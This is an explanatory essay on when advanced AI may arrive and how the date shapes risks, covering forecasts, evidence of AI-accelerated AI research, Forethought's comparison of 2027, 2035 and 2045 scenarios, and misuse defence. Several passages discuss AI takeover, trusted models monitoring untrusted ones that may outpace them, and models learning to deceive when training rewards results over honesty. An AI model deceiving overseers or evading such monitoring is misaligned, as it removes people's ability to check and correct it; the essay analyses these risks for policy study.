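# How the Timing of Advanced AI Shapes Defence During the Transition

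## What are the milestones, and how uncertain are their dates?

The timing of advanced AI covers both when AI systems will reach certain levels of ability and how quickly they will move from one level to the next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build systems that match and then exceed skilled people at intellectual work. Such systems could bring large benefits, but they could also help attackers break into computer networks or design pathogens, give one company or government power over everyone else, or escape human control. Protection against these dangers takes time to build, and the time available depends on dates that nobody knows. Forecasts that informed people made in 2026 range from 2027 to the next century.

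### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. A firm could give such a system its accounts or contracts and get back work of ordinary professional quality. The definition is imprecise, and some people already apply the term to the systems of 2026. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. It would surpass them in fields such as engineering, law, persuasion and military planning, as chess engines have long done in chess.

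Automated AI research is a narrower milestone than AGI and may come before it. AI reaches this milestone when it can do the work of AI researchers without them, so a company could keep improving its models without its research staff. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A parliament might still be preparing for its first hearing when a four-month takeoff ended, whereas a ten-year takeoff would leave time for two or three elections. The transition is the longer period that starts with automated AI research and lasts until a settled order exists in a world with superintelligence.

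A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was not enough, because the United States still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. A state whose six-month lead in AI gave it weapons a century ahead of its rivals' would probably have such an advantage.

Delay affects state risk and transition risk differently. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, if keeping nuclear missiles on alert carries a 1% chance of accidental war each year, the chance over thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and it rises with every further year. Transition risk is the danger people run once, by passing through a change. A test pilot runs such a risk on the first flight of a new aircraft. Delaying the flight by a year does not make it more dangerous, and makes it safer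 if the engineers use the time well.

### Why the curve leans to the right

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a named milestone. It nearly always has a long right tail, much of which arises because the waiting time is the remaining progress divided by the speed. Suppose AI has ten units of progress to go, and a forecaster thinks speeds of 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 units a year are equally likely. The waiting times are then 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, so the two slowest cases are ten years apart while the two fastest are only three. Uncertainty about how much progress remains also lengthens the right tail, because researchers may need ideas that nobody has yet identified as missing, while the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today.

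Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a curve of this shape in early 2026. His milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to after 2050, so it extended three years before the median and more than twenty years after it. Under the same curve, the chance of arrival was 28% in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that.

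The philosopher Toby Ord gives a broader probability distribution for a somewhat different milestone, AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median had not changed and that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

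### What forecasters said by the end of 2026

Ord's dates did not change, but the AI Futures Project's moved considerably earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Coding agents had improved faster than the three expected. A larger shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. At that point, roughly, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival of anyone in the group, had put even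 odds on this happening before 2029.

The group now gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This is the same milestone as on Kokotajlo's earlier curve, but the range is for the whole team and is not his own median.

The group estimated these dates in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent pace gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the acceleration the group now believes in, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on evidence from a single company, Anthropic, and the group names one outside report on that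 company as its biggest influence. The group's model, even on Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had also given less than a 4% chance to acceleration of this size by November 2026. The group has some possible explanations but no firm conclusion. The surprise is a reason to expect the milestones sooner, but also to trust the model's next output a little less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but not quite with its size. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if an unhindered industry had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

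*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, even though the panel has a reputation for long timelines. It gives roughly 40% by 2050, so even odds come only some years after that.

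The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one profession, while the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, as a commercial product that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. But the forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach similar capabilities. The AI Futures Project's stronger milestone also covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

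Past forecasts help somewhat in deciding between them. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.Leaders' six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to eighteen months. Todd's own guess, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054; Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also tended to underestimate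 the pace. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

These misses were on test scores, revenue and mathematics, not on the date of AGI itself. The cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared. The record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is little help in deciding how much earlier, because a system can reach the top score on a mathematics test years earlier than forecast and still fail at a tenth of what an office manager does in a week.

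### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The report that moved so many forecasts in November concerns a feedback loop in which AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps more. If this loop has begun, extrapolating from past progress driven by humans will give dates that are too late. Evidence on whether it has begun now comes from inside three leading companies, and varies considerably in kind and strength.

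The strongest evidence that AI R&D has accelerated is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important when it began in late 2025.

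The headline figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

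If the doubling is real and computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as they were. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches this result by treating a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. The growth rates of the two add, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that their rate of improvement has risen by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up is itself uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

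Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, where both are equally important, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make progress two to three times faster without extra experiments, labour must therefore speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speedup to around ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put it at about twelve. The two figures are strikingly close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's inputs are rough. On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress.

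Anthropic's position is more guarded than METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who compared the policy with METR's report, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

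In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how agents performed inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

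A doubling in seven months is fast, but it is a doubling in the success rate on tasks, and OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures. Uneven gains across tasks limit how much a whole project speeds up. If agents did 80% of a project's work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, one step after another, the project would go only five times faster. OpenAI says that humans are still central to the work, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

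In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Recursive self-improvement in this sense includes AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug the next model. Such help could be substantial and still only keep progress at its old pace, as ideas get harder to find. The newspaper also links it to more frequent launches, but each release may be a smaller step. A remark in an interview is not enough to establish whether progress is speeding up, and the answer may differ between companies. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other companies' models, which would fit Anthropic having sped up more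 than its rivals. The evidence supports a real acceleration in at least one company, probably smaller than the headline claim, but does not establish whether it extends across the industry.

### Why early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together

Forecasters who expect automated AI research soon usually expect a short takeoff as well. One reason is that software can improve faster than the supply of chips can grow. A better training method can go into the next model within weeks or months, on chips the company already has, while a chip factory takes years to build. If automated research arrives in the next year or two, it will be largely because of better software, and the new AI researchers can start improving that software further at once. If software progress stalls instead, both the milestone and the progress after it must wait for more chips, more power stations and perhaps robots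 to build them.

Whether a software loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether its gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 20% more time, ten take 13 years. With the same starting speed, a modest difference in returns separates a fast takeoff from a slow one. One of the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues collect, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assumes that the loop accelerates on software alone and puts superintelligence about a year away.

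The difficulty of mechanising thought affects both how long AGI takes to arrive and how long superintelligence takes to follow. Suppose capability grows tenfold each year. If thought is easy to mechanise, AGI might require ten times today's capability and superintelligence a hundred times more than AGI, so the first step would take one year and the second two. If it is hard, the steps might require factors of a thousand and a million, and would take three years and six. The difficulty lengthens both steps, without the first delay causing the second. A long wait for AGI is therefore some evidence that takeoff will be slow.

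Early arrival tends to lead to a fast takeoff, but several things could break that link. Takeoff could still be slow if experiments became the bottleneck, since ten times as many ideas would help only so much without more chips to test them on. New algorithms also do nothing until someone trains a model with them, and good training data may run short. METR saw no sign that such limits were close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the absence of any observed bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns among METR's central conclusions. That evidence covers one company over about a year, and a takeoff would have to continue well beyond the range anyone has observed.

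People could also deliberately slow progress, through laws or agreements between companies. And a loose definition of AGI can make its arrival seem unconnected to that of superintelligence when the two are linked. Someone who calls a fairly modest system AGI will report an early date for AGI and a long gap before superintelligence, but part of that gap is time still needed to reach AGI in the stricter sense.

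The opposite exception, a late arrival followed by a fast takeoff, is also possible. Today's methods might stall because one idea is missing, while companies keep installing chips for other uses. Whoever found that idea in, say, 2045 could immediately run it on far more hardware than exists today, without the years of building that would otherwise have slowed the takeoff.

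## Which dangers dominate if advanced AI comes early, and which if it comes late?

If AI research is automated in 2027, people will have had little time to learn how to control the systems doing it, and a handful of American companies will probably own them. If this happens in 2045 instead, governments and researchers will be better prepared, but the world will have spent nearly two more decades exposed to war and engineered pandemics, and China may have taken the lead in AI.

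The fullest comparison of early and late dates is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle the arrival of advanced AI. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without judging how likely each date is. The 2027 date matches the AI Futures Project's most recent forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, and 2045 is the closest of the three to the median date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Taylor and MacAskill call the note rough and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

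### The world at each date

If automation comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to achieve it, in a world much like that of early 2026. AI use would still be limited in government and in industries other than software. No binding international agreement would cover the most advanced systems, and the US government would spend little on AI safety research. Better software would drive a fast takeoff. People working on AI safety would have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to use it to train staff and get projects working.

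The main dangers at this date are AI takeover and the seizure of power by a small group. The most practical ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to restrain stronger, untrusted ones. The trusted systems monitor the stronger ones, grade their work during training, help secure vital computer networks and assist with safety research. If AI capabilities jump within a few months, the trusted systems may no longer be able to interpret what they are checking. A fast takeoff also helps anyone planning a coup, since whoever controls the leading system could be far ahead of every rival before courts, legislators or other companies react. Taylor thinks it 85% likely that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and puts the chance of a coup at 22% if it did.

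If advanced AI arrived in 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's front-runners. China would have a substantial chance of leading, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. AI at least as capable as early 2026 systems would have had almost a decade to spread, so a health ministry or a bank would have long experience of what such systems do well and badly. Some harms would also have arrived, including AI-generated propaganda and wider access to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Takeoff would probably be slower than if it came in 2027. Taylor's estimate of coup risk under American dominance falls to 10%, while the chance of China gaining a decisive strategic advantage rises from 10% to 30%.

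By 2045 AI would have been part of ordinary economic life for years. Researchers would have had almost two more decades to work out how to control it, and during a slower takeoff they could use many human-level AI systems to work on the problem. AI takeover would be least likely then, and Taylor's figure for an American coup falls again, to 7%. The danger of authoritarian dominance grows, in which a state such as China uses its lead to impose its rule on everyone else. Taylor gives China a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage by then.

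### Why some risks fall with time while others accumulate

AI takeover and AI-assisted coups are mostly transition risks, so extra years of preparation can reduce them. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. At 15%, its resources would triple in eight years and grow about twelvefold in eighteen. Governments and other funders would also have more time to notice the problem, and advances in fields such as mathematics and computer security might provide new tools.

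A slower takeoff adds warning time to these gains. Forethought expects it to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, and ranks catastrophes such as pandemics ahead of concentration of power. This order makes sense because hardly anyone gains from a pandemic. Warning is less useful against a danger that some people want, such as a coup, because they will try to hide it and to weaken the people who could stop it.

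Engineered pandemics and great-power war are largely state risks, meaning that they add up for as long as the world remains exposed to them. The years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, since AI could help people design pathogens before it helps anyone build reliable defences, and rival powers may fear what the other is about to gain. These risks would shrink once superintelligence provided the defences, or once one country dominated or several agreed on a stable division of power. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-wrecking war or pandemic were 0.5%, waiting from 2027 to 2035 would add a risk of about 4%, and waiting until 2045 nearly 9%.

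The yearly risk may not stay constant, though. Pandemic risk depends on how many people could make a biological weapon, for how many years, and how well the world could detect and contain any outbreak. If ten thousand people have the means for one year before superintelligence arrives, that is ten thousand person-years of danger. If a million people have the means for ten years, it is ten million, and defences would have to cut the danger from each person-year a thousandfold to keep the total risk the same. More time brings both better defences and more potential attackers, and Taylor does not claim to know which grows faster.

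It is even harder to say whether early or late AI makes war more likely. Taylor suggests that in a very sudden takeoff, one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals noticed there was anything to fight over. A very slow takeoff would leave time for treaties. The danger of war may therefore be greatest at speeds in between, when a country can see its rival pulling ahead but has no time to negotiate. Takeoff tends to be slower if AI comes later, so delay could first raise and then lower the danger of war during takeoff. However, the chance of a war before takeoff rises with every year of waiting.

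### A calculation with four probabilities

Taylor and MacAskill also tried to put these changes on a single scale by estimating how good the future would be if AI did not take over. A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, sets the value of a future under AI takeover at 0 and that of the best achievable future at 1. To simplify, they assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best one, and that four things have to go right over the next century or so to reach it.

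First, the world must avoid a group of fewer than twenty people gaining control of nearly all its resources. Second, it must avoid any other catastrophe that kills everyone or badly damages civilisation. Third, enough of the people with power must have values that would lead them to good conclusions if they reflected carefully. Fourth, the reflection and bargaining must work. People could fix their values too early or fall for manipulative ideas, and groups with different values could threaten one another instead of trading. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the four gives the chance that all four steps succeed. For Taylor's 2027 scenario, this is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21.

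| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.801 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| No other catastrophe | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.955 |
| Good-enough values | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.137 |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.416 | 0.401 |
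| Product as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the printed 0.14. Correcting this cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. MacAskill's product for 2045 is also slightly off, and correcting it raises his figure for the same advantage from 58% to 62%. Both still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 third, although for MacAskill the last two are almost level.

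Taylor and MacAskill disagree far more about how good the future would be than about the effect of the date. Taylor's result for 2027 is nearly five times MacAskill's, and most of the difference comes from the row on values, where Taylor has 57% and MacAskill 16%. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies from the start would reach good enough conclusions. Rejecting that idea should give a higher total but might not change the ranking of the dates.

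Dividing each 2035 factor by its 2027 counterpart shows where the ranking comes from. In Taylor's estimates, the later date improves the odds on concentration of power by 5%, on values by 14% and on reflection by 10%, and worsens those on catastrophe by 1%. In MacAskill's, the first three improve by 8%, 22% and 21%, and the odds on catastrophe worsen by less than 2%. Between 2035 and 2045, most of the change in Taylor's estimates comes from reflection, which falls from 55% to 40% but barely changes in MacAskill's. Most of the change in MacAskill's estimates comes from values, which falls from 19.5% to 13.7%.

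These rows also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor describes the numbers for catastrophe, values and reflection as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. Part of the reasoning also depends on an adjustment for competence, and nobody knows how large it should be. Taylor expects a society that came through a sudden takeoff in 2027 without a coup or a takeover to do better at the later steps than its lack of preparation would suggest, because it would have shown great competence, more than a society that got through a gentle takeoff in 2045.

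If the rows on values and reflection were the same at all three dates, 2035 would beat 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's, and would beat 2045 by 8% and 10%. If Taylor's 2027 figures for values and reflection were eight percentage points higher, 2027 would come first. Forethought warns that Taylor and MacAskill could easily have ranked the earliest date highest with a slightly different model or on a different day. Before the exercise, they had expected later dates to look better because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. The prospect of a Chinese lead did most to change their minds.

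The row on catastrophe barely affects the ranking, even though it includes the state risks. Its estimate falls by two points between 2027 and 2045 for Taylor and by three for MacAskill. Someone who thinks the years before superintelligence are much more dangerous could apply the 0.5% yearly risk from the earlier example to Taylor's 2027 figure. That would lower the 2045 estimate from 95% to about 89% and the product from 0.157 to 0.146. State risk would have to be several times larger to matter as much as the guesses about values.

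The first row changes little from date to date, but the causes behind it change a great deal. Taylor assumes that a Chinese decisive strategic advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time. Multiplying out Taylor's inputs gives these contributions to the risk:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup under American dominance | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Concentration under Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
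| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The total for 2045 is slightly higher than the 25% in Taylor's table, which gives only approximate inputs. On these assumptions, the chance that a tiny group rules the world is between 20% and about 25% at every date, but the group would most likely be American in 2027 and Chinese in 2045. A defence against coups in American companies would therefore address nearly four-fifths of the risk in 2027 but less than a tenth in 2045.

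The calculation assumes that AI takeover does not happen. Forethought thinks takeover is less likely if advanced AI comes later, but gives no probabilities. The range of plausible numbers is wide. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk if strong international cooperation allows ten years of intensive safety work and a slow takeoff, and 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These cases differ in political will, not date, but they suggest how much preparation could matter.

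If the risk of takeover were 40% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 20% in 2045, multiplying Taylor's corrected values by the chance of avoiding takeover would give 0.126, 0.192 and 0.125, making 2027 and 2045 almost equal. On MacAskill's values, 2045 would be nearly 30% better than 2027. A moderate fall in takeover risk could therefore cancel the case for preferring 2027 to 2045, but not the advantage of 2035.

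### Do later dates favour China?

In Forethought's 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Taylor's estimates favour China, with a 50% chance of a Chinese decisive strategic advantage against 35% for an American one. In 2026 the two countries are close in model quality but far apart in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the gap in chatbot performance had nearly closed.

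A seven-month lag matters more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If takeoff lasted four months, the follower would still be working with pre-takeoff systems when the leader reached superintelligence. The follower would also stay seven months behind throughout a ten-year takeoff, but the leader might never gain enough of an advantage to dominate. An early date favours the United States partly because it leads now and partly because a fast takeoff would magnify even a small lead.

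The gap in chips also favours the United States for the rest of this decade. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many as the American company Nvidia in 2026, each with roughly a seventh of the performance. That comes to about 25 times less computing power. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030. The longer report from Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for Chinese production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even then, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

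American policy may widen this gap now and narrow it later. Rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require data centres outside the United States to have an American licence to supply Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power. Such centres provide about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Tencent said that its next generation of models could take longer to develop. Domestic supply cannot quickly make up the loss, since China's main chipmaker is already running at 98% of capacity. But the rules also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, which would help them mainly in the 2030s.

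When the Trump administration loosened chip controls in December 2025, Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that the case for strict controls depends on how near superintelligence is. It favoured looser controls because AI progress seemed to have plateaued. Progress accelerated in 2026, so the same reasoning now supports tighter controls.

After 2030, the case for China winning rests on manufacturing. A late takeoff may have to wait for hardware, and China already installs more industrial robots than any other country. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than reach AGI. That focus makes China less likely to win an early race, but it would help in one decided by industrial capacity.

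Still, being good at manufacturing does not establish that China would be ahead. Huawei could reach Nvidia's present level after Nvidia has already advanced beyond it, since Nvidia plans to introduce denser chips and stacked circuits before the end of the decade. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but makes no forecast for 2045. Equal odds are a fair way to express ignorance about 2045, but Taylor's odds of 50 to 35 in China's favour require a further argument. The result depends on those odds. If the 2035 odds still held in 2045, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would be about 81% rather than 75%, and the first row would show no decline.

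### Would a Chinese lead concentrate power more?

Both authors put the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% under Chinese dominance. MacAskill's figure for the United States is 10 to 20%, depending on the date. The estimate for China is higher because one party already controls its government, army and courts, and its leaders face no competitive elections. A coup in the United States would have to overcome rival companies, independent judges, state governments and officers who have sworn loyalty to a constitution.

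*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* challenges the comparison from the point of view of someone who is a citizen of neither country. It argues that people who assume AGI would be better under the American government rarely justify it, and that a foreigner may have no vote under either system. More fundamentally, constitutions restrain leaders largely because leaders need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that fights, administers and produces would remove that need in Washington as well as in Beijing, and whoever held office then might not give up power.

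This objection is a reason to raise the American figure, particularly for a fast takeoff. If both countries had the same 35% risk of extreme concentration at every date, Taylor's first row would be about 67% for 2027 and 70% for both later dates, so its penalty for 2045 would disappear. Chinese politics could also change a great deal in nineteen years, as it has more than once in the past century, so present institutions are a weak guide to 2045.

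But the risks are unlikely to be equal. Before AI can replace an army or a civil service, there will be a period when people can still refuse, publish, sue or quit, and American institutions give them more ways to do so. The gap between 50% and 10 to 20% is a judgement about how much those institutions would matter under extreme pressure that no country has experienced. A smaller gap seems as reasonable, and would make a late arrival of advanced AI look less bad.

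A Chinese lead could also raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rivals, so it has a strong motive to keep AI under control, but officials who fear punishment for bad news may hide signs that a system is escaping control. Because the United States leads today, if China overtook it, its lead would probably be small, and both sides would be afraid to slow down.

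### Is the current kind of AI unusually safe?

Nearly all of Forethought's considerations suggest that the risk of takeover is higher if advanced AI arrives early. The main exception concerns how developers train AI. Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they understand in detail what people value before developers train them to act on it. A system that learned only from winning strategy games such as StarCraft would lack this understanding, and teaching it human goals would probably be much harder. Superintelligence in 2027 would most likely be built with present methods, whereas by 2045 researchers might have replaced them with something less benign.

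However, a model can understand human values without being guided by them. Training on human text teaches it what it needs to know to behave well, but also much of what it needs to know to deceive, and later training on difficult tasks may reward results more than honesty. The argument also assumes that an early superintelligence would still resemble today's models. In a fast takeoff, automated researchers might try thousands of new training methods within months, and the resulting system could differ from today's models as much as one that took human researchers twenty years to invent. People would also have far less time to examine it.

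Anthropic researchers have described a safety plan that suits the current kind of model and does not assume that developers will get the training right first time. Developers audit a model for signs of bad aims using several methods at once, including examining its internal workings. When they find something, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans. This procedure can use whatever advantage present methods offer, but each round takes time. If one audit and retraining took three weeks, a four-month takeoff would leave room for about five rounds, and a three-year takeoff for about fifty. Advanced AI that comes early might therefore be easier to correct, but developers might have too few rounds in which to correct it.

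## How long do defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads?

While a developer has the only copy of a model, it can still audit and retrain it. Anyone can download, alter and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so after release the developer cannot correct every copy or take the model back. If the model can break into computer networks, anyone who downloads it can use it to do so. Hospitals, banks and governments need to have their defences in place before the release, and whether they do depends partly on how early they saw the danger coming.

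### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time defenders have an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner offers the idea as an alternative to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner shares their fear of hacked power grids and new bioweapons, but thinks these controls would eventually fail and would greatly restrict people's freedom in the meantime.

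Her argument depends on the difference between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed level of capability. The frontier is whatever the best models can do at the time. Training these models may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so export controls can limit who does it. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. It may be extremely expensive when a company first achieves it, but it gets cheaper every year, and export controls won't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

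Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI. At that rate, an attack that needed $50,000 worth of AI would need about $300 worth two years later. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for hacking or biology could be quite different. *The Price of Progress*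 (2025) cites other estimates, from about a threefold annual decline on one mathematics test to a thousandfold decline for some levels of performance. But even a threefold annual decline would cut the AI cost of an attack by almost 90% in two years, which is enough to support Toner's argument.

One way to lengthen the buffer is to start it earlier, by forecasting specific dangerous abilities. Some AI companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When OpenAI released its research agent Deep Research, it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In Toner's view, this was enough warning that work on defences should have begun at once. General forecasts of AI progress are less useful because most forecasters have underestimated its pace, so warnings based on their dates would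 tend to come late.

The other way is to make the capability spread later. Leading companies keep their best models closed, and open-weight equivalents follow after a delay. Toner values this delay and supports limited efforts to extend it. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want something similar, such as holding back open releases for a year or two, and would be more convincing if they said so.

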